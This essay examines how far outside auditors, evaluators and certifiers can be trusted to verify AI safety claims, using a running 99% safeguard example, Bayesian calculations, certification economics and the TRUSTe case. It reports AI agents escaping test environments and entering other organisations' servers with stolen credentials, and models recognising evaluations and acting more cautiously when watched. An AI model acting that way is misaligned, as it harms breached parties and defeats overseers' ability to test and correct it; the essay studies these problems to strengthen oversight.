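# When the verifier is the weak point: relying on third parties to produce and check claims about AI

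## What a verifiable claim is, and where outside parties come in

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often claim that a model refuses to help with weapons, that users' data stays private, or that a training run followed the company's own safety policy. Customers, regulators, insurers and the public act on these claims but mostly can't check them, because the company holds the evidence and interpreting it takes specialist skill. So they rely on outside parties, such as auditors, testing laboratories, government institutes and the researchers who write benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule). These parties have weaknesses too. An auditor, for example, may lack the skill or access to find a fault, or may have a reason not to look very hard.

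### From a promise to a checkable statement

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. When it appeared, AI companies were publishing many ethics principles. Such principles are not binding, and it is often unclear what would count as following or breaking them. Outsiders could seldom tell whether companies acted on their principles, which led to accusations of "ethics washing".

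Brundage and colleagues mean claims that evidence can make more or less likely, and they concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all. This is a looser sense of verification than in formal verification, where a mathematical proof establishes with certainty, under stated assumptions, that a program has some property.

A claim is verifiable if someone could find out whether it is false. For example, a developer's model may have safeguards, meaning filters and trained refusals that stop it from answering dangerous requests. The developer could make a verifiable claim by stating that the safeguards on a named version of the model block at least 99% of requests for help in making chemical weapons. No observation could contradict a promise like "We take safety seriously," and "Our safeguards are robust" is almost as hard to check.

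The developer still has to specify in the claim whether a request counts if the user disguises it as a scene in a novel or spreads it over ten messages, whether a partial answer counts as a block, and whether the requests come from curious members of the public or from an attacker who has spent a week looking for a way in. Each of these choices affects the percentage. Even then, a screenshot of one failure on social media doesn't refute the claim, because the claim allows for one failure in a hundred. Refuting it requires counting failures over a defined set of requests, which few outsiders can do.

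Engineers who assess safety-critical systems distinguish between a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two. Here the claim is the 99% figure. The evidence might be a test log showing that the safeguards blocked all 299 requests sent. The argument is the reasoning from the log to the figure, part of which is arithmetic. If the safeguards blocked exactly 99% of such requests, the probability of their blocking 299 randomly drawn ones in a row would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. At any lower block rate, the probability would be smaller. Blocking all 299 therefore supports the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. A test of 100 requests would be too small, even if all were blocked, because safeguards that block only 98% would produce that result about 13% of the time.

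This argument holds only if the requests were randomly drawn. If the test's author wrote 299 blunt requests but real attackers send disguised ones, the claim may well be false even though the log is genuine and the arithmetic is right. An auditor who confirms only that nobody tampered with the log has not checked whether the evidence supports the claim.

### The CSIRO pattern and its drawback

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes verifiable claims in its Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, a collection of reusable solutions to recurring problems in building AI responsibly. *Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts* addresses users' inability to judge the qualities of an AI system or compare it with its rivals. It proposes a platform where developers post statements about a system, model or dataset, each with a mechanism that substantiates it. Auditors could issue certificates,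 and users could report faults through an issue tracker or examine the system themselves with analysis tools. The platform would also control who sees what and handle disputes.

CSIRO lists two drawbacks. One is cost, and the other is that some claims depend on third parties to generate and verify them, who may not always be trustworthy. CSIRO covers the second drawback in one sentence and offers no remedy.

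The technologies that CSIRO cites as existing uses of the pattern don't supply one either. The best known is a web standard, now called Verifiable Credentials, for securely exchanging claims that third parties have verified. A customer can use such a credential to confirm that a particular firm signed the 99% certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the firm ran the tests properly.

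CSIRO's wording also covers two jobs, generating and verifying. An evidence producer makes the material on which a claim rests, such as a benchmark, leaderboard or test report. A verifier judges whether that material supports the claim and vouches for the finding. One organisation often does both, as when an evaluator writes its own harmful requests, sends them to the model and certifies the result. The jobs are still worth distinguishing because a faulty benchmark can mislead every honest verifier that uses it, whereas a careless verifier spoils its own certificates.

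### The chain behind one certificate

Suppose an outside firm certifies the 99% claim. Several parties may stand between the developer and whoever acts on the certificate, each taking something on trust from the others.

| Party | Part in the 99% claim | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | States the claim; supplies the model and the documents | Its own staff's measurements |
| Test maker | Writes the harmful requests and the rule for scoring a block | That the requests resemble those that real attackers send |
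| Evaluator | Runs the test, counts the failures, issues the certificate | That the test is sound, and that the model it received is the one customers use |
| Accreditor | Finds the evaluator competent and impartial for this kind of work | That the evaluator works on an ordinary day as it did under inspection |
| Relying party | Buys, insures, invests in or permits the system | All of the above |

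The relying party usually sees only the result of this process. An insurer setting a premium, for example, can't tell from a certificate whether the test set behind it was good or stale.

Evaluations vary greatly in how much the evaluator has to take on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading this. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. Only at the top level could they rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at level 1, recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. If this is right, no certificate issued today can rule out that a determined developer fooled its evaluator.

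Product testing has standard terms for who does the checking. In a first-party check, the developer examines its own system. In a second-party check, someone with an interest in using the system examines it, such as a hospital group trying out a model before signing a contract. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither the supplier nor a user. The hospital has every reason to assess the model honestly, but its findings are for its own use and may never reach anyone else, whereas a third party's findings can serve thousands of relying parties at once. However, a firm can count as a third party even if it depends on the developer for most of its income.

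### Why outsiders need verifiers at all

Developers could instead publish everything and let the public judge, but they currently publish much less. Brundage and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, and is rarely enough to tell whether the results generalise or whether the company softened or withheld bad ones.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In the running example, a full record of the chemical-weapons test would give malicious actors a list of working attacks, because it would include every request that got through. Publishing the record would also spoil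 the test, since a developer could tune its safeguards to the published requests and score 99% next year with no gain in safety. Commercial sensitivity is harder to assess from outside, because the company itself decides what counts as sensitive.

Even full disclosure would not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. If a professional auditor cannot work from documents alone, a hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to manage it.

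Cost is another reason to rely on third parties. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues gives the example of academics who want to study large AI systems impartially but lack the computing resources of industry. Even customers who could afford to test a model would waste effort if each repeated the same work. One verifier can do it once for everybody, but then its mistakes affect everybody too.

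Other industries have long used the same arrangement. In finance, an accountant reads a company's ledgers in confidence and publishes an opinion for investors, who do not see the ledgers themselves. The 2026 paper argues for an equivalent, "frontier AI auditing", in which third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable models. Many of its authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the proposal. But their premise that readers should distrust companies "checking their own homework" is reasonable regardless of that interest.

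### The White House accord

Until the autumn of 2026, this was mostly a subject for policy papers. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. By then, three of the six companies had disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

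The signatories promised four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether it does. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. Three of these layers are first-party checks, although the board committee has some distance from management, so the auditor is the only source of outside scrutiny.

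All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism and only broad requirements for the outside assessment (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Deadlines came later, when officials met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI (both are Elon Musk's). The White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

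The accord also has no rule about who may do the assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by a second practitioner, makes a similar plea, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both practitioners have a commercial interest, and entry rules would suit Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance. But anyone can check the factual part of the complaint against the wording in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives no qualifications for the "independent external auditor or evaluator".

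The wording also lets the company define the claim being checked, because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what is intended. If a developer intends its safeguards to stop 90% of chemical-weapons requests and they stop 91%, an auditor could truthfully report success. The timetable makes this worse, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. The December statement also describes the job differently, as hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and omits the word "independent". That may be loose drafting, but monitoring a model and assessing a company's controls are different jobs, and the auditor needs to know which one it has been hired to do.

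For now, each signatory can define a suitable verifier for itself, and Anthropic has done so. In October it announced that evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, and that they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It has begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees, and METR will publish its results. These conditions are reasonable, but Anthropic set them and chose the evaluator even though it is the company being evaluated.

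## How much a verifier's word adds to a claim

Once the auditors hired under the White House accord start to report, customers and regulators will have to decide how much weight to give a favourable finding. A common view is that a verified claim is only as credible as its verifier. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

1. The relying party cannot examine the evidence, so the certificate is its only new reason to believe the claim.
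2. A certificate is a reason to believe a claim only to the extent that the verifier would have been less likely to issue it if the claim were false.
3. An incompetent verifier, or a captured one (one whose findings serve the party it checks), would have issued the certificate about as readily if the claim were false.
4. So a certificate from such a verifier gives the relying party little or no reason to believe the claim.

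### Relying on someone who has seen the evidence

A verifier's reliability affects how much reason the relying party has to believe a claim, but not whether the claim is true. Safeguards that block 99% of chemical-weapons requests do so whether a careful laboratory or a crooked one tested them. If an insurer learns that its certifier never ran the tests, it loses its reason for thinking the safeguards are strong, though it hasn't learned that they are weak.

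The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it, given good reasons to think that an expert has it. But a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the certifier never ran the tests, nobody in the insurer's chain has it.

Hardwig also explains why attacking the speaker, usually a fallacy, is fair here. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such accusations matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments. A hospital therefore has to consider the certifier's motives, which a rival laboratory could ignore if it had the test log and access to the model.

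Hardwig holds that the layperson's reasons are evidence about the expert, not about the claim. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues instead that a good reason to trust the expert is itself evidence for what the expert says. The calculations below are based on the second view, but on either view the layperson's belief depends on whether the expert did the work.

The slogan overreaches in one respect, because its first premise often fails. A relying party may have had good reason to believe the claim before anyone certified it, or other researchers may have tested the model and published their results. The claim can then be far more credible than its verifier, though how much the certificate adds still depends on the verifier.

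Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes two ways new information can defeat a belief. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable source then says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's report no longer supports the conclusion, but this gives us no reason to think that all swans are white, since he may have been right by accident. Pollock calls such information an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. Proof that a firm never ran its tests undercuts the 99% certificate. A rival's log in which 30 of 300 requests got through rebuts the claim. McGrath (2021) points out in *Undercutting Defeat* that one piece of information can do both.

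Philosophers disagree about whether undercutting requires people to know what their belief rests on. McGrath discusses Scott Sturgeon's example of a milk taster who thinks she judges milk by taste but really judges it by smell. When someone tells her, wrongly, that she is hallucinating smells, she sees no reason to doubt her verdict on the milk, and Sturgeon holds that her belief remains justified. McGrath replies that Pollock's account is roughly right for beliefs that people infer from other beliefs, and beliefs based on a certificate are usually of this kind. Still, a hospital that bought a model on a consultant's advice may be in the taster's position. If it doesn't know that the advice rested on a certificate, it won't reconsider when the certifier is disgraced.

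How can someone who can't judge the evidence judge the verifier? Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things a novice can go on: the arguments that experts give, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Someone buying a certified model is badly placed on several of them. The arguments are often confidential, for example. Interests are easier to discover, and they can matter a good deal. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. (Companies may also have picked more promising drugs to study.)

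Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide. They work because some expert statements later become easy for anyone to check. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day everyone can see whether the prediction was right. Claims about a safeguard's block rate seldom become easy to check in this way.

### The calculation

Goldman shows that a second person's agreement adds nothing to a claim if that person is just as likely to agree when the first person is wrong as when the first is right. This holds whether the second person agrees 80% of the time or 40%. If a developer says its safeguards work, and a verifier is equally likely to endorse that claim whether or not it is true, the endorsement is no evidence that the safeguards work. A strict verifier can fail this test as easily as a lenient one. If a firm rejects 60% of applicants at random, its approval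 of the rest is no evidence that their claims are true.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a verifier's approval adds to a claim. It is the probability that the verifier approves a true claim divided by the probability that it approves a false one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after approval equal the odds before approval multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose the relying party initially thinks the 99% claim is as likely to be true as false, and the verifier passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The ratio of those two rates is 4.5. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the verifier would pass 90 true and 20 false, so about 82% of the certified claims would be true.

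If there is also a 30% chance that the verifier is captured and passes everything, it passes true claims with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3, or 93%, and false ones with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3, or 44%.

| Verifier | Passes a true claim | Passes a false claim | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly not captured | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 30% chance of capture | 93% | 44% | 2.1 | 68% |
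| 30% chance of capture, otherwise never wrong | 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 77% |
| Certainly captured | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

The third row shows that technical skill can't make up for doubts about a verifier's honesty. With a 30% chance of capture, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however good the tests are.

A refusal, on the other hand, lowers belief in the claim from 50% to 11%, with or without the 30% chance of capture. In this model a captured verifier never refuses, so any refusal must come from an honest one.

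The calculation assumes that capture is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. This probably overstates the value of a pass, since a developer with a false claim has more to gain from capture. If the chance of capture is 10% for true claims and 50% for false ones, the average is still 30%, but belief after a pass reaches only 60%. The result also depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand. Someone who thought it only 20% likely would raise that to 53% after a pass from an honest verifier, and to 35% if the chance of capture were 30% whether or not the claim was true.

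### When a certificate counts against the claim

A certificate can lower belief in a claim, rather than just leave it unchanged, because developers choose whether to seek one. Suppose a certifier approves every applicant, and 20% of developers with true claims apply, compared with 60% of those with false claims. Out of 100 developers of each kind, 20 with true claims and 60 with false ones get certified. Someone who was 50% confident in a developer's claim should drop to 25% on learning that the developer has a certificate, or rise to 67% on learning that it doesn't.

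Careful testing can offset this. With the same applicants, the honest verifier from the table would raise a ratio of one third to 1.5, and a pass would raise belief to 60%. But if there were a 30% chance that the verifier had been captured, a pass would lower belief to 41%, even though the verifier would probably be honest.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) found a real case among websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy practices. TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their self-assessments. Edelman looked up about half a million of the most popular websites in data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave a fresh email address to each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs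 it found, then scanned for spyware.

By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5%). Trustworthy sites were less than half as likely as untrustworthy ones to carry the seal, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Because nearly all popular sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests, the seal lowered the probability that a site was trustworthy only from 97.5% to 94.6%. The same ratio would lower the probability of a claim that started at 50% to 31%.

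The difference persisted when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and also among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways of failing an automated test. A rival seal from BBBOnLine, which examined applicants more thoroughly, seemed to do better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287. But that advantage was not statistically significant, and the estimate was in the opposite direction among sites with forms or downloads. The study is therefore good evidence that a lax seal attracted worse sites, but weak evidence that a stricter one attracted better sites.

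TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusions, saying that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting the study, since Edelman counted the sites that held the seal after any refusals and changes. A better reason for caution is that Edelman, as the paper discloses, sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a for-profit company with its own way of rating websites.

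If users had known how sites got the seal, they would have ignored it and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that many users learn slowly, so reputable early members lend credibility to later ones. TRUSTe's membership lists are consistent with this. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. People who know how sites get a seal like this should trust a site less for having it, but everyone else continues to trust the site more.

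### Three harms

A weak verifier can harm relying parties in three ways. First, the verifier may be one that would have passed the claim even if it were false, so its approval adds no support and belief should return to its starting point. Second, the choice of verifier may be evidence that the claim is false, as in the TRUSTe case, and belief should then drop below its starting point. Third, people may skip other checks because of the certificate, or read it as covering more than it does. This third harm can occur even when the verifier is honest and competent and the claim is true.

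Certification can do harm when it displaces a better check. Suppose a hospital would have run its own trial, as accurate as the honest verifier in the table, and bought only models that passed. At a starting belief of 50%, 18% of the models it bought would have come with false claims. If it skips the trial because a captured firm has certified the model, that share rises to 50%. Regulators can make the same mistake. Edelman recounts that in 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private certifiers as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, citing TRUSTe's and BBBOnLine's seals in particular.

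TRUSTe's privacy programme set no limit on how much email a site sent or what software it offered, but many users also took its seal as a general sign of good business practice. One certified site, Direct-revenue.com, made advertising software known to install itself without consent. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* reported that TRUSTe did not handle cases about software applications. According to one commenter, TRUSTe's website did not explain this exception anywhere.

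Some of the 50 untrustworthy sites in Edelman's study may have followed every TRUSTe rule, so we can't tell from the study which certificates were false passes and which were accurate but misunderstood by users. Gratis Internet is a clearer case of a false pass. TRUSTe cleared the company after complaints in 2004, but the New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

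The 99% certificate can be misread in similar ways. It covers only how one version of one model responds to requests for help with chemical weapons. A buyer who takes it to mean the model is "safe" may assume it also covers biological weapons or the privacy of patients' records, or that it still holds after the next update.

### Chains of verifiers

The 99% certificate is sound only if the test requests resemble real attacks, the evaluator scored the answers correctly and the tested model is the one that customers use. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or 73%. With seven such conditions, the chance that all hold is 48%. For three conditions to have a 90% chance of all holding, each would need a chance of about 96.5%.

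The 73% is the probability that the certificate is sound, and the claim may be true even if the certificate isn't. Suppose a sound chain never makes a mistake and a broken one passes everything. The 27% chance of a break then has the same effect as a 27% chance of capture. The likelihood ratio is 3.7, so a pass raises belief from 50% to 79%.

Independence matters less here than one might expect. If the three links always failed together, the chain would hold 90% of the time. If no two failed together, it would hold 70% of the time. Shared causes of failure therefore make a chain more reliable, but they make verification less reliable when several verifiers check the same claim separately.

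An accreditor vouches for the evaluator, but it is not another link of this kind, because the evaluator may have done good work even if the accreditor was careless. The accreditor's approval is a reason to raise an estimate of the evaluator's reliability, say from 90% to 95%, only if the accreditor can tell good evaluators from bad ones. Relying on an accreditor extends the layperson's dependence on experts rather than ending it, as Hardwig says of asking one expert about another.

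Long chains are not always a reason for distrust. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have said how a given number in it was obtained. One author was still confident in the result, and expected another group to improve on it with a new technique within three years. Physicists can accept long chains partly because others will measure the same thing again. An AI certificate lacks that protection if nobody repeats the checks behind it.

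### What a profit-seeking certifier reveals

Even an honest certifier may prefer to reveal little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

A certifier can profit from certificates that reveal nothing. Suppose goods are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, spread evenly, and sellers know the quality of their own goods. Every seller buys a certificate that reveals nothing, and buyers assume that any good without one is worthless. A certified good then sells for the average value of $50, so every seller, even the one with the worst good, will pay the certifier almost $50. If the certificate revealed the exact quality, sellers whose goods were worth less than the fee wouldn't buy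 it.

This extreme result depends on its assumptions. When sellers can choose how good to make their product, a certifier gives them a reason to improve it. Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* that the certifier's best policy in this case could range from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure. Lizzeri also assumed that sellers know their own quality, but an AI developer may not know its true block rate until someone measures it.

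Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, studied sellers who start out uninformed and can hide a bad result. They found that the most profitable certificate is one that only some sellers buy. Sellers who get bad results stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from sellers who were never tested. A less precise certificate can leave buyers better informed overall, because more sellers buy it and disclose the result. They note that only about half of US municipal bonds are sold with a finely graded credit rating, while the much coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the US dishwasher market.

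How certifiers charge also affects how much they reveal. Regulators have proposed flat fees, paid in advance, so that a certifier earns no more for a good grade than for a bad one. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, found that a certifier limited to flat fees can earn as much as one without that limit, but only by lumping low-quality sellers together with high-quality ones. Their model leaves out dishonest certifiers, so it captures the information lost under flat fees but not any gain in honesty.

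Pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*. A pass on the 99% claim likewise wouldn't show whether the safeguards blocked 99.1% of requests or 99.99%, even though a model that blocked 99.99% would let through about a ninetieth as many. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that vaguer certificates can make capture less likely by limiting the bribes a certifier could collect, so withholding exact results need not be a sign of corruption.

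Whether a certifier stays honest at all is the subject of Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*. In this model a new producer arrives in each period with a product whose quality is somewhere between 0 and 1. The certifier can test it for a fee, or take a bribe to certify it as perfect. Buyers who catch one false certificate never trust the certifier again. Honesty pays if

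δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p).

Here p is the fee and c is the cost of a test. The right-hand side is the bribe, 1 − p, multiplied by λ, the fraction of the bribe's value that the certifier enjoys. On the left, (1 − 2p) is the share of producers who buy honest certificates, and (p − c) is the profit on each certificate. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, so the left-hand side is the value of all future honest business.

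Suppose tests cost nothing, bribes keep their full value and the fee is 0.25, which is what a monopolist would charge if buyers always trusted it. Honest work then earns 0.125 per period on average, while the bribe is 0.75, or six periods' profit. Honesty pays only if δ is at least 0.857. A somewhat higher fee lowers this threshold slightly, because it reduces the bribe the certifier can extract. Strausz concludes that honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than a trusted monopolist would choose.

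Strausz also finds that one large certifier is easier to keep honest than several small ones, because it has more future business to lose. He finds that price competition tends to produce a monopoly. Lizzeri, who does not consider bribery, finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything.

Strausz's result depends heavily on buyers learning the true quality of every product after using it. This is often unrealistic for AI safeguards. A hospital whose staff never ask about nerve agents won't discover whether the model blocks 99% of such requests or 90%. If buyers caught only one false certificate in ten, a certifier that took a bribe would risk, on average, only a tenth as much future profit. In the example above, δ would then have to be at least 0.98 for honesty to pay.

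## Competence, access and freedom to report

Even an unbiased verifier can pass a false claim. It may not know how to find the fault, the developer may not let it look in the right place, or it may find the fault and have no right to publish it. A verifier therefore needs the competence to design and interpret a test that could show the claim to be false, access to the models, records and people that the test requires, and the freedom to report the result.

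A verifier can have any two of competence, access and freedom to report and still lack the third. For example, a firm with full access to a developer and freedom to publish whatever it likes would still lack competence if it tested the chemical-weapons safeguards with 300 blunt requests when real attackers disguise theirs.

Outside evaluators can miss an incident if they get access to a model too late. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could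 not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from this argument, because it is a safety evaluator that was then preparing to work inside AI companies. But even a very skilled evaluator can't learn from a finished model what an earlier version did.

A verifier may also lack the freedom to report what it finds. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to assess OpenAI's internal tests under a contract that bars it from publishing results on models OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If its staff found a serious fault in such a model, they could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

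These conditions only partly match the best-known account of trustworthiness in management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Mayer, Davis and Schoorman attribute trustworthiness to ability (skill in the relevant field), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (sticking to principles that person accepts). Competence is ability, but access and freedom to report aren't traits of the verifier, because the developer grants or withholds them by contract. A hospital could be satisfied with a verifier's skill and character and still receive a worthless certificate if the contract restricts what the verifier can see or report. Integrity still matters, since an honest verifier will refuse such terms or at least disclose them.

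### What a clean test can support

As calculated earlier, if about 300 representative requests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, n requests without a failure put the rate p below about 3/n, because the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Showing that the safeguards fail less than once in a thousand requests would take about 3,000 requests without a failure.

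A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. The evaluator could then no longer certify the claim at that confidence level, even though the safeguards had blocked 99.7% of the requests.

All of this depends on the test requests being representative of real use. Suppose one real request in ten is disguised, and the safeguards block 99.9% of blunt requests but only 80% of disguised ones. They block 97.9% overall, so the claim is false. A test of 300 requests drawn from real use would almost certainly reveal this, because the safeguards would block all 300 less than once in 500 tests. If all 300 requests were blunt, the safeguards would block every one in 74% of tests. Sending 3,000 blunt requests would give a more precise block rate for blunt requests, but would not measure the overall rate.

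Nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from, so choosing the requests takes knowledge of chemistry and of how attackers work, which statistics can't replace. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same point about capability tests. A score of 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions predicts a similar score on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set, and people outside the test may find approaches that the evaluators never tried. The paper therefore treats test results as lower bounds on a model's capabilities. By the same reasoning, there are at least as many ways round a safeguard as an evaluator finds.

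A sample can also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment and safeguard decisions to thresholds that rely on evaluations. In the running example, suppose the model recognises 80% of the test requests and refuses all of those, regardless of how it would respond to real ones. Only about 60 of the 300 requests then show how it would respond to real requests, and 60 clean results put the limit at about 5%. The evaluator would need 1,500 requests to bring the limit back to 1%, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

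The evaluator usually doesn't know how often this happens. According to Krywko, Transluce reported in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be talking to them. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the identity they presented. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person was presented as an employee of an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models no longer show this visibly and that the field doesn't know how to solve the problem.

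Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points apply to the 99% claim. Using real conversations would avoid the problem of the model recognising a test, but few of them involve chemical weapons, and an evaluator that waited for enough real attacks would be measuring the safeguards after they had failed.

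### Whether evaluators keep pace

The record for 2026 is mixed. METR lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a developer's internal monitoring, which is meant to catch AI agents misbehaving inside the company. One METR employee did this at Anthropic in March, and another did it at OpenAI in October with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises turned up vulnerabilities that METR calls novel. Small teams of skilled outsiders can evidently still find faults in the leading developers' defences, but we can't tell from these exercises how many they missed.

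Timing is a bigger weakness. METR published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. After the report but before either review, it published a pre-deployment evaluation of another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Brundage and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. The 99% certificate, for example, might lapse whenever the developer retrains its filter.

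Krywko notes that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so relying parties have no formal test of an auditor's competence. Funding is less scarce than it was, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Chiodo's requirement that an audit team match the development team role for role is hard to meet, because developers are hiring from the same small pool of specialists.

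### Four kinds of access

Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments still rely on publicly available information and products. An evaluator may also see internal documents, examine the model's internal workings or interview staff. Each of these helps in assessing the 99% claim, but the evaluator still relies on the developer for something else.

| Access | What the evaluator can find out | What it still takes on trust |
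|---|---|---|
| Querying the model from outside | Whether the model blocks the requests that the evaluator sends | That the model treats the evaluator like any other user |
| Internal documents | How the developer tested the safeguards, and which tests failed | That the documents are accurate and nobody has left any out |
| Model internals | Signs that the model recognises tests, or could answer if someone removed its safeguards | That this is the version customers use |
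| Staff interviews | Why staff chose those tests, what worries them, and which documents to ask for | That staff know the answers and feel free to give them |

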